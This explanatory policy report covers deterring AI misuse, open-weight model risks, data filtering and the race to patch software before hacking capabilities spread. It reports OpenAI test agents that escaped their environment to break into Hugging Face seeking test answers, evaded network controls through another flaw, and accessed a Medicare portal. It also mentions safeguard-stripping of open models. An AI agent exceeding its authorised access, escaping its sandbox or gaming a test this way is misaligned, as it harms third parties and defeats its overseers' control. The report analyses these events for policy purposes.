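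Resilience can be worth paying for even if it deters nobody. Suppose a port loses $10 million each day it is closed, and attackers close it three times in ten years. If it takes ten days to reopen each time, it loses $300 million. With spare equipment and trained staff, it reopens in two days and loses $60 million. The preparations are worth up to $240 million to the port even if the attackers' behaviour doesn't change. If the port's tolerance of attacks encouraged more of them, they would have to become five times as frequent to cancel the benefit.

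*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) compares resilience with other measures in a computer model. One state considers a cyberattack on another's critical infrastructure, and the defender chooses among five measures, including better resilience, sharing intelligence with allies, and offensive cyber operations. The researchers ran 1,000 versions of the model with different assumptions about what each measure costs, how often it deters an attack and how much damage it prevents.

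In the model, resilience did consistently well at both deterrence and damage limitation. But the researchers assumed its deterrent effect, based on earlier studies and the judgement of seven junior analysts, so the model can't show that resilience deters anyone.

The model is more useful for comparing what happens when deterrence fails. Measures that relied on punishment were sometimes the best choice, but sometimes among the worst because they did nothing to limit the damage if the attacker went ahead. Using the researchers' average assumed values, an attack costs the defender about $220 million if the defender has invested in resilience and about $370 million if it has relied on offensive operations. Resilience costs $50 million more up front, so its net saving is about $100 million when neither measure prevents the attack.

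## What can still be denied once a dangerous AI model is public?

Hardening and recovery protect the target of an attack. With AI, defenders can also try to keep attackers from getting a dangerous model or running it. They have fewer options once the model is public, and which ones remain depends partly on how it became public.

### Four ways to lose control of a model

The simplest way for a dangerous model to become public is for a known developer to publish its weights (its trained parameters), which strangers can then misuse. A government can threaten the developer with fines or require it to test the model first, but it can do little about strangers it can't identify. Licences may forbid harmful uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as hard to enforce. It cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which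 Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. It also points out that if one company withholds a model as too dangerous, another can publish a similar one with minimal evaluation.

Weights can also leak. The main deterrent to an anonymous thief is the developer's own security, which a government can encourage by penalising developers who guard their weights carelessly. But people with legitimate access can leak weights too, and when there are many of them, the leaker can be hard to identify. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

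Someone can also alter a public model and upload the new version anonymously. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Developers can mark the weights to help investigators recognise a copy. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, compares these techniques to fingerprinting and acknowledges that people can get around them with some effort. Even if the mark survives, it identifies only the original developer, not the person who altered the model or the person who used it.

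An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, may do something nobody authorised. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of its agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They were looking for the answers to the test.

A prosecutor can threaten the company running an AI agent, even though threatening the agent itself with prison would be useless. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why OpenAI wasn't facing charges under American computer crime law. He added that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

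Denial can stop an agent's attempts, but it may not discourage the agent from making more. In early July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had taken control of a server that supplied them with software packages, and their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI blocked the routes they had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. Two days later, an agent trying to reach the internet ran into OpenAI's network controls and got around them through a different flaw in the same server software. The agent lost almost nothing in the failed attempt, and denial displaced it from one method to another.

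OpenAI later found that the model could show over 100 times less of this behaviour in the same kind of test when it ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. That safeguard is useful for a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, but somebody who has downloaded a model can choose different instructions.

| What happens | Whom a government could deter, and how | Who may be impossible to punish | What could still stop them |
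|---|---|---|---|
| A known developer publishes weights and others misuse them | The developer, through penalties or testing rules | The people who misuse them | Protecting likely targets |
| Somebody steals and leaks weights | A careless developer, through penalties | The thief and later users | Better security before the theft, protected targets after it |
| An altered copy appears anonymously | The original developer, if it broke a rule | Whoever altered, uploaded or used it | Removal by hosts, protected targets |
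| An agent acts without authorisation | The company running it, through penalties | An operator using downloaded weights anonymously | Tighter controls on the agent, protected targets |

### Tracing hosted and downloaded models

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much a provider's records can help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) said that an autonomous agent had broken into the company's systems. The company didn't know whether the agent used a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model without any. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but couldn't name a suspect.

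On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged suspicious activity on the company's own systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored online and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It said so publicly a day later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

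OpenAI could also withdraw the models. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of internal models involved and had locked away their weights. Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

However, records are only useful if somebody acts on them. In late June, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity on the internal network to the hacking tests but decided they didn't need to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

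In another case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access on 18 June to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and nobody noticed for about two months. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent had been researching public medical spending. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

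OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June, but OpenAI discovered this only in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier tests and training runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox. The agency that received the email did not notify the country's cyber intelligence service until 15 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

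If somebody had carried out either attack with a downloaded model on their own computers, no provider could have identified the attacker from its records. Investigators would still have had some evidence. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and a human attacker might have left traces by renting a server or opening an email account. But investigators followed that kind of evidence after the Olympic attack, and the trail ended in Kazakhstan.

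Careful criminals have a reason to prefer downloaded models, because nobody monitors them. If providers of hosted models get better at catching misuse, some criminals will give up, but others will probably switch to downloaded models.

### The steps between a model and the harm

Bernardi and colleagues break the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a dangerous capability, the capability spreads to users, and somebody uses it in a way that could do harm. If that use succeeds, it causes an initial harm, which leads to wider damage. Governments and companies can intervene before any step. The paper concentrates on the last three steps, which society can still influence after a model has spread. It divides the measures into avoiding, defending against and remedying harm.

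In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can help avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by giving very few of them access to sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can still remedy some of the harm. For example, it could keep false documents among the real ones, so a government that buys the stolen plans can't be sure they work.

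The same approach applies to terrorists who use AI to attack the electricity grid. International agreements to prosecute them might help avoid the attack. AI that finds and repairs software flaws would defend against it. Backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid would remedy some of the harm.

In this scheme, avoidance includes deterrence by punishment or denial, though defences and remedies may also deter some attackers. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" more broadly, to mean society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. They offer the scheme to help generate ideas and don't claim that any particular measure works.

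Some measures need the cooperation of whoever trains or releases the model, which makes them useless against someone who refuses to take them.

| Measure | Who has to act | Does it work against a hostile releaser? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data | The developer | No, if the releaser trained the model |
| Protecting weights from theft | The developer | Yes against a thief, no if the developer wants to publish |
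| Removing a model from websites | The host | Yes, but earlier copies remain |
| Refusing to rent out computing power | Cloud providers | Yes, except against people with their own equipment |
| Guarding the materials, passwords and systems an attack needs | Suppliers and possible victims | Yes |
| Recovering from the attack | Victims and governments | Yes |

### Filtering the training data

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This training may still leave dangerous knowledge in the model, and people who have its weights can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply. A more thorough approach is to keep that knowledge out by removing documents about, say, biological weapons from the model's training text.

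The *Deep Ignorance* experiments tested this approach. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford trained models on filtered text, then tried to restore the harmful abilities through further training. According to the UK AI Security Institute, filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting such training as defences added after the original training. It didn't noticeably worsen the models' other abilities. Casper and colleagues say that filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, but that it also removed many harmless documents.

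O'Brien worked on both the experiments and the later paper, and the Institute was describing its own research, so these aren't independent assessments. A tenfold improvement also means less if the older defences were weak. If they would have delayed a skilled attacker by an hour, the new ones would delay the same attacker by ten hours.

Other studies have had mixed results. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while keeping useful ones. But a version of filtering applied to gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, didn't work. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details, which are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much text they removed or how much they spent to remove it.

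Filtering seems to work best for broad areas of science. It has worked less well for very specialised topics and for behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. Hacking may be particularly hard to filter, since much of what an attacker has to know about a computer system is also useful to its defenders. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, would need stricter filtering.

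Filtering makes the model a worse source of dangerous knowledge, but it can't prevent a user from giving the model a scientific paper to read. Someone who already has the right documents may still get help understanding them.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

A developer that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to protect the weights. One precaution is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store them. If a model takes up a terabyte and the connection allows one megabyte a second, copying it would take more than 11 days. That gives staff time to notice, but OpenAI's experience in June shows that they also need to recognise what they are seeing.

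Developers also have to guard against their own agents. During the July tests, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a computer cluster in the company's cloud systems. This is a reason to store model weights where agents can't reach them, although it doesn't prove that the agents could have copied any. OpenAI has since moved the models involved into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

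All this protects weights that the developer wants to keep secret. It doesn't help if the developer publishes them, or if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model.

### Hosts and computing power

After release, a host can remove a model without the releaser's consent, but many people may download it first. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face alone. That is about 100,000 a day, so if a similarly popular model turned out to be dangerous, removing it after one day would leave many copies in circulation, even if some people had downloaded it several times.

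The UK AI Security Institute still thinks removing a dangerous model can slow its spread. Removal is more promising for an obscure anonymous upload, provided the host finds it before many people do. Finding it won't be easy, because Hugging Face already had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues.

A cooperative developer can reduce the risk by releasing a model in stages. It can first offer access through its own service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. This also gives defenders an adaptation buffer, which is time to prepare before everyone can have the model.

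People who have downloaded the weights still need computers to run them, and cloud providers can turn away suspicious customers. This would seriously hinder someone who wants to run thousands of agents at once, but it would matter less to someone who only needs a few answers from a small model. People can also avoid the cloud by using their own computers, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack. A criminal group with similar equipment could do the same.

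Limits on computing power can also slow the development of dangerous models, but the cost of training a model of a given capability keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 needed at least $4.6 million of computing power to train in 2020. Two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that could have supervised a handful of developers in 2020 would need to supervise many more to control the same level of capability.

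### Bottlenecks and recovery

Even a very capable model can't do much harm by itself. A biological attack needs physical materials, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse a dangerous request. A hacker needs a flaw in the victim's software, a stolen password or a careless employee.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used exposed login credentials and software flaws. One agent found the credentials of 14 users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Agents also uploaded specially designed datasets that made Hugging Face's computers reveal secrets and run the agents' commands. Cancelling the exposed credentials in time, or repairing the flaws, would have blocked those routes.

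Hugging Face rebuilt the affected computers and replaced its credentials before knowing who had attacked it. Defenders can take measures like these, near the end of the chain, without cooperation from whoever trained or released the model.

But there is also less evidence that these measures would work against more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by international experts, found that resilience efforts are uneven and largely untested. A hospital that has practised for a power cut has some idea how it would cope with a brief attack on the grid, but it knows much less about how it would cope if hundreds of AI agents looked for weaknesses in its backup systems at the same time.

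### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

Restricting open-weight models became an urgent question in Washington after the Chinese company Moonshot AI produced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that a White House official accused Moonshot of improperly using American models to build Kimi K3. This raised fears that the government would ban open-weight models.

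More than a hundred companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face, opposed a ban in an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that modified versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argued that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect attacks and practise responding to them. Researchers can examine open models for flaws, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The signatories added that if the world relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

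Hugging Face's investigation that month offers some support for this. The company first asked hosted models to analyse records of the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Using this model also kept the stolen credentials in the records on the company's own computers.

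An open model helped one defender in this example, but a single case can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hosted providers could solve part of the problem by loosening restrictions for trusted investigators. Hugging Face itself said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He also opposed a ban, and agreed that open weights increase access to AI and give customers more control. He thought banning American businesses from using the models would be pointless as a safety measure, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

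Amodei thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release. He also doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable open and closed models, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against companies that train their models on large quantities of a competitor's output.

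The two sides disagree mainly about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model, and the answer may depend on the kind of attack. The letter's main example is cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then repair it. Amodei's main example is biology, where finding a weakness in the human immune system doesn't produce a cure or get it to eight billion people.

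Both also have commercial interests. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of trying to hamper its Chinese competitors. Amodei denied this.

Testing before release is the more cautious policy, since it could reveal a danger while the developer can still keep the weights private. But it relies on developers submitting their models or on governments forcing them to, and it would not stop an anonymous leaker. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons.

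### Releasers who don't want to cause harm

Denial works on attackers who want their attack to succeed. Many people who publish weights want something else. A company may want customers or influence, and a researcher may want the prestige of having built the best open model. Misuse is a side effect for them, so better firewalls or a faster vaccine would take away little of what they hope to gain and would barely deter them. This is an inference from their motives, and researchers have not measured the effect.

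Better defences might encourage a company to release a dangerous model. Suppose a company would gain 100 by publishing a model and expects misuse to do 1,200 of harm to the public. If lawsuits and a damaged reputation would make the company lose a tenth of that amount, or 120, it keeps the model private. If better defences halve the expected harm to 600, the company would lose only 60, so it publishes the model. The public then suffers 600 of harm that it would otherwise have avoided, although the same defences also protect it against models that others would have released anyway.

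Denial has more effect on someone who leaks a model to cause chaos, since good defences make chaos less likely. But a leaker who mainly wants to embarrass the developer has succeeded as soon as the weights are online.

Discouraging a release made for customers or prestige would require denying the releaser an audience. Hosts could refuse to list a model that hasn't passed a safety test, and cloud providers could refuse to offer it. That might change the plans of a company that depends on them to reach buyers, but it would do little to stop a hobbyist who is happy to share the file with a few hundred strangers on a forum.

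## Can software be fixed before dangerous hacking capabilities spread?

Defenders can use an adaptation buffer to make software safer. They have to find and repair its flaws before attackers have a model that can exploit them.

The term "adaptation buffer" comes from the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. The buffer begins when a capability first appears in a restricted model and ends when models with that capability become widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that governments should concentrate on using the buffer well, because they can't make it last forever.

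### Delaying the spread or preventing it

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation, meaning keeping AI that could help with catastrophic attacks away from terrorists and other malicious users indefinitely. In Toner's summary, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would make the models less likely to help attackers.

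She accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. AI may make it much easier to sabotage infrastructure or build biological weapons, and some people will try. Existing defences can't reliably stop them, and a single successful attack could kill thousands or even millions.

Toner objects that the restrictions would stop working, because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, as it did with GPT-3. She says a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

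The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, so a government can monitor the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enormous data centres. Keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, away from everyone is much harder. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

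Toner still favours some restrictions because a delay lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start work earlier. She suggests using the time to help infrastructure operators change their security practices, build the best models into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She isn't a cybersecurity expert and offers these only as examples.

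A supporter of nonproliferation could reply that a delay achieves little if the defences still aren't ready when it ends, and Toner doesn't promise that they will be. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer.

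She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. Societies have often adapted when people misused new tools, but they have never had to deal with machines more capable than people. She is much less confident that adaptation would help if people lost control of such machines.

The two sides may be closer than they sound. When Toner questions people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, want permanent restrictions, which are easier to justify if defenders can't finish their work in that time.

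### How long the buffer lasts

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability, according to *Open-weight models*, which the research group Epoch AI published in May. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. Even a short lag can mean a noticeable difference in ability. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

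Hacking ability doesn't necessarily spread at the same speed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The better of the two, GLM-5.2, came out in June. On 70 short tasks that test particular hacking skills, it did about as well as the best closed models from February. It did less well on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, where it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November.

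The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was worse at the network attack but much cheaper. At advertised prices, one attempt cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for the closed models, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with a closed model.

AISI warns that these figures don't predict how soon open models will match two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April, those two showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever seen.

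AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, the model behind the July dispute over open weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5.

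Kimi K3 also tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome would have been running code of its choice, which it never managed but the best models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. UK AISI and CAISI didn't use these results to estimate how many months Kimi K3 is behind. They concluded that it can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no staff or security software trying to stop the attack, so the test is weaker evidence of what Kimi K3 could do against well-defended companies.

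In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Defenders may have less time to fix software if attackers find a way around the safeguards on a hosted model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Three days later, Amazon told White House officials about a way to bypass them, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

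### A patching timetable

Suppose defenders have a powerful model for 150 days before attackers get an equivalent. They take 30 days to find a set of serious flaws and 45 days to write and test patches for them. After that, half of the machines still unpatched install the patches every 90 days.

In this invented example, the patches are ready on day 75. When the buffer ends on day 150, about 56% of machines are still exposed. The patches reach half of all machines on day 165, which is 15 days too late.

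| Scenario | Days to find flaws | Days to write patches | Days for half of the remaining machines to install them | Machines still exposed on day 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original timetable | 30 | 45 | 90 | 56% |
| Much faster finding | 1 | 45 | 90 | 45% |
| Much faster finding and patching | 1 | 10 | 90 | 34% |
| Installation twice as fast | 30 | 45 | 45 | 31% |
| All three improvements | 1 | 10 | 45 | 12% |

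Finding the flaws almost instantly still leaves 45% of machines exposed. Installing fixes twice as fast helps more than drastically shortening both earlier steps.

AI does most to speed up finding software flaws. It can also write patches, though a programmer still has to check that a patch works and doesn't break something else. AI does much less to speed up installation. A factory, for example, may have to stop production to update its computers, and its managers may want to test the patch first.

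Gunnar Hellekson, an executive at the software company Red Hat, estimates that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. He also says that, by some measures, attackers now start exploiting a flaw seven days before defenders learn it exists (TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*). Red Hat sells help with this problem, but its own products have delays too.

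In October, an Anthropic researcher reported a serious flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Linux developers released a four-line fix in the middle of the month. By 31 October, neither Ubuntu nor Red Hat, which distribute their own versions of Linux, had finished preparing it for their users, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). One security researcher found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the kind of connection an attacker would need, and saw signs that someone was already searching for them.

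Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can study what it changed and then attack machines that don't have it yet. Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. In the example, an attacker with a similar tool could start on day 75, when the patches come out, instead of waiting until day 150.

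The timetable is also too pessimistic because attackers ignore most flaws. Of roughly 95,000 that researchers catalogued in 2026 up to mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A defender who patches the listed flaws first can avoid a lot of danger with little work. But the list omits flaws exploited only in attacks that nobody has noticed, and cheaper AI may make it worthwhile to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore.

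### What Project Glasswing achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders time to fix software before dangerous hacking capabilities spread. It gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, rather than the public, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

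In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare. In October it began moving the members into a broader programme that gives security professionals different levels of access.

By 22 May, the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered serious, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic didn't give a total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

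Anthropic published figures for its own search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software, including some programs that large companies depend on. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

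Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because it was still early in the 90 days that researchers customarily give maintainers before publishing a flaw. It said some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding to the work of people who already had too much to do.

By November it had reported many more flaws, including less serious ones. The figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026) and cover all Claude models.

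| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. That share may rise, since many of the reports were recent. But as Anthropic points out, a patch can exist without being widely installed. The 629 patches are only at the start of the third step in the timetable above.

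Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is more critical. He found only 217 flaws listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's own total is higher, perhaps because it publishes the details of a flaw only after giving the software's maintainers time to act. Garrity also found 1,654 duplicates. Anthropic had removed duplicates from its November totals, which made some lower than in October, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

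The quality of the reports also seems to vary. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, though that figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers may never fix. But Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of the first 34 reports he checked weren't security flaws and six were minor flaws. One project is a small sample, but Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check. False alarms among these take up time maintainers could spend on patches.

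Other researchers are also using AI to find and report flaws, so quickly that the reports are slowing down the work of fixing them. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because people were using the same AI tools to find the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, used to receive about nine security messages a month and now receives about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

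### Could older models have found the same flaws?

Restricting Mythos gave defenders less of a head start if attackers could already find the same flaws with other models. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, soon achieved results comparable to Mythos's on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, also reported that its system for coordinating several models could match Mythos.

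If these claims are right, keeping one model private doesn't stop others from finding flaws. But the R Street Institute doesn't report how many false alarms the firms' models produced, or whether the firms used Anthropic's published results to decide where to search, which would have made the flaws much easier to find.

Finding a flaw is also easier than using it in an attack. The British and American testers told Kimi K3 about the flaws it was supposed to exploit, and it still never gained full control. Vidoc and Aisle used older models than Kimi K3, so their tests are weak evidence that those models could carry out the attacks.

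Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, goes further than R Street and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also complains that Anthropic expects people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic agrees that many available models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The claim about exploitation has some independent support, since Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

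The buffer may already be over for finding ordinary flaws, while some of it remains for carrying out complicated attacks. Defenders can benefit too, because a small software company doesn't need access to Mythos to start checking its code.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

AI is making it cheap for attackers to find usable flaws. In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the core of Linux and produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Hackaday calculates that they cost about $1,279 each, while Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, has historically paid $20,000 for one such attack.

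These attacks work only for someone who already has limited access to the machine, but they show how AI could weaken deterrence by denial. If such an attack is the attacker's only expense and its cost falls from $20,000 to $1,279, the chance of success has to be about 16 times lower to discourage the same attacker.

On the other hand, a single patch can protect everyone who installs it. How much that helps depends on whether attackers' models find the same flaws as defenders' models. If they do, every repaired flaw is one fewer for attackers to use. The duplicate reports that annoy Torvalds suggest a lot of overlap, and the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have noticed overlap too. But everyone may be finding the easiest flaws first. During the ten days of OpenAI's search, other people patched more than 100 further flaws of the same general type.

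Large software firms are in the best position to fix their software before dangerous hacking capabilities spread, because they have the money and engineers to repair their own code and can send patches directly to millions of customers. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 security fixes in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Attackers were known to be exploiting only one of the flaws it fixed, according to Hackaday.

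Companies can also fix flaws faster when they don't have to coordinate with volunteers. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, they used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. If companies keep patching at this rate and check new code before they release it, their software could become much safer than it was before AI, though their customers still have to install the patches.

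### Hospitals, small utilities and old equipment

A hospital usually can't fix the software in its scanners. It has to wait for the manufacturer to write a patch, then find a time when no patient needs the machine. Giving the manufacturer a better AI model may help more than giving one to the hospital. Many of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June supply software to others, so hospitals could benefit without having access themselves. But they would still be among the last to install the patches, and an attack in the meantime can stop treatment, as it did at Heritage Valley.

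Small water and electricity companies often lack the money and expertise to fix their software. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says hackers, including those working for governments, have traditionally found these companies easy targets. As large firms become harder to attack, more hackers may turn to small ones. CSIS thinks small businesses can reduce the danger by moving their data to cloud providers with better security. That would help a water company less if its pumps rely on an old control computer.

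Equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports is the worst case, because it may never get a patch. In the timetable, 100% of these machines would still be exposed on day 150 and on day 1,500. If AI finds a flaw in such a machine, attackers can keep using the flaw until the owner replaces the machine or puts another defence in front of it.

Sometimes a fairly simple defence can protect a system before a patch arrives. While Linux users waited for patches in October, Red Hat and another distributor published firewall rules that blocked the rare type of internet traffic an attacker needed. A hospital could similarly keep an old scanner off the internet and require multi-factor authentication to reach it from another computer. Anthropic recommends basic measures like these because they don't depend on a patch arriving in time.

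Over several years, AI may well make large firms' products safer while leaving organisations with old equipment in more danger. CSIS expects "severe vulnerability" before AI defences are fully in place, and warns that attackers could move faster than defenders during that time. It also notes that the strongest results for defensive AI so far come from trials and other controlled settings. Protecting a small utility with outdated equipment would be much harder.

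### Paying for repairs

The Stimson Center argues that governments are spending too much effort on keeping powerful models away from attackers and too little on helping defenders. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are only six to nine months behind closed ones, so restrictions can't protect anyone for long. It would prefer to put the money and political attention into faster patching and more resilient systems. It also worries that restrictions give a few companies and government agencies too much power over AI.

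As evidence of neglect, it points out that the Trump administration's executive order of 2 June was vague about improving security. The administration had also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers.

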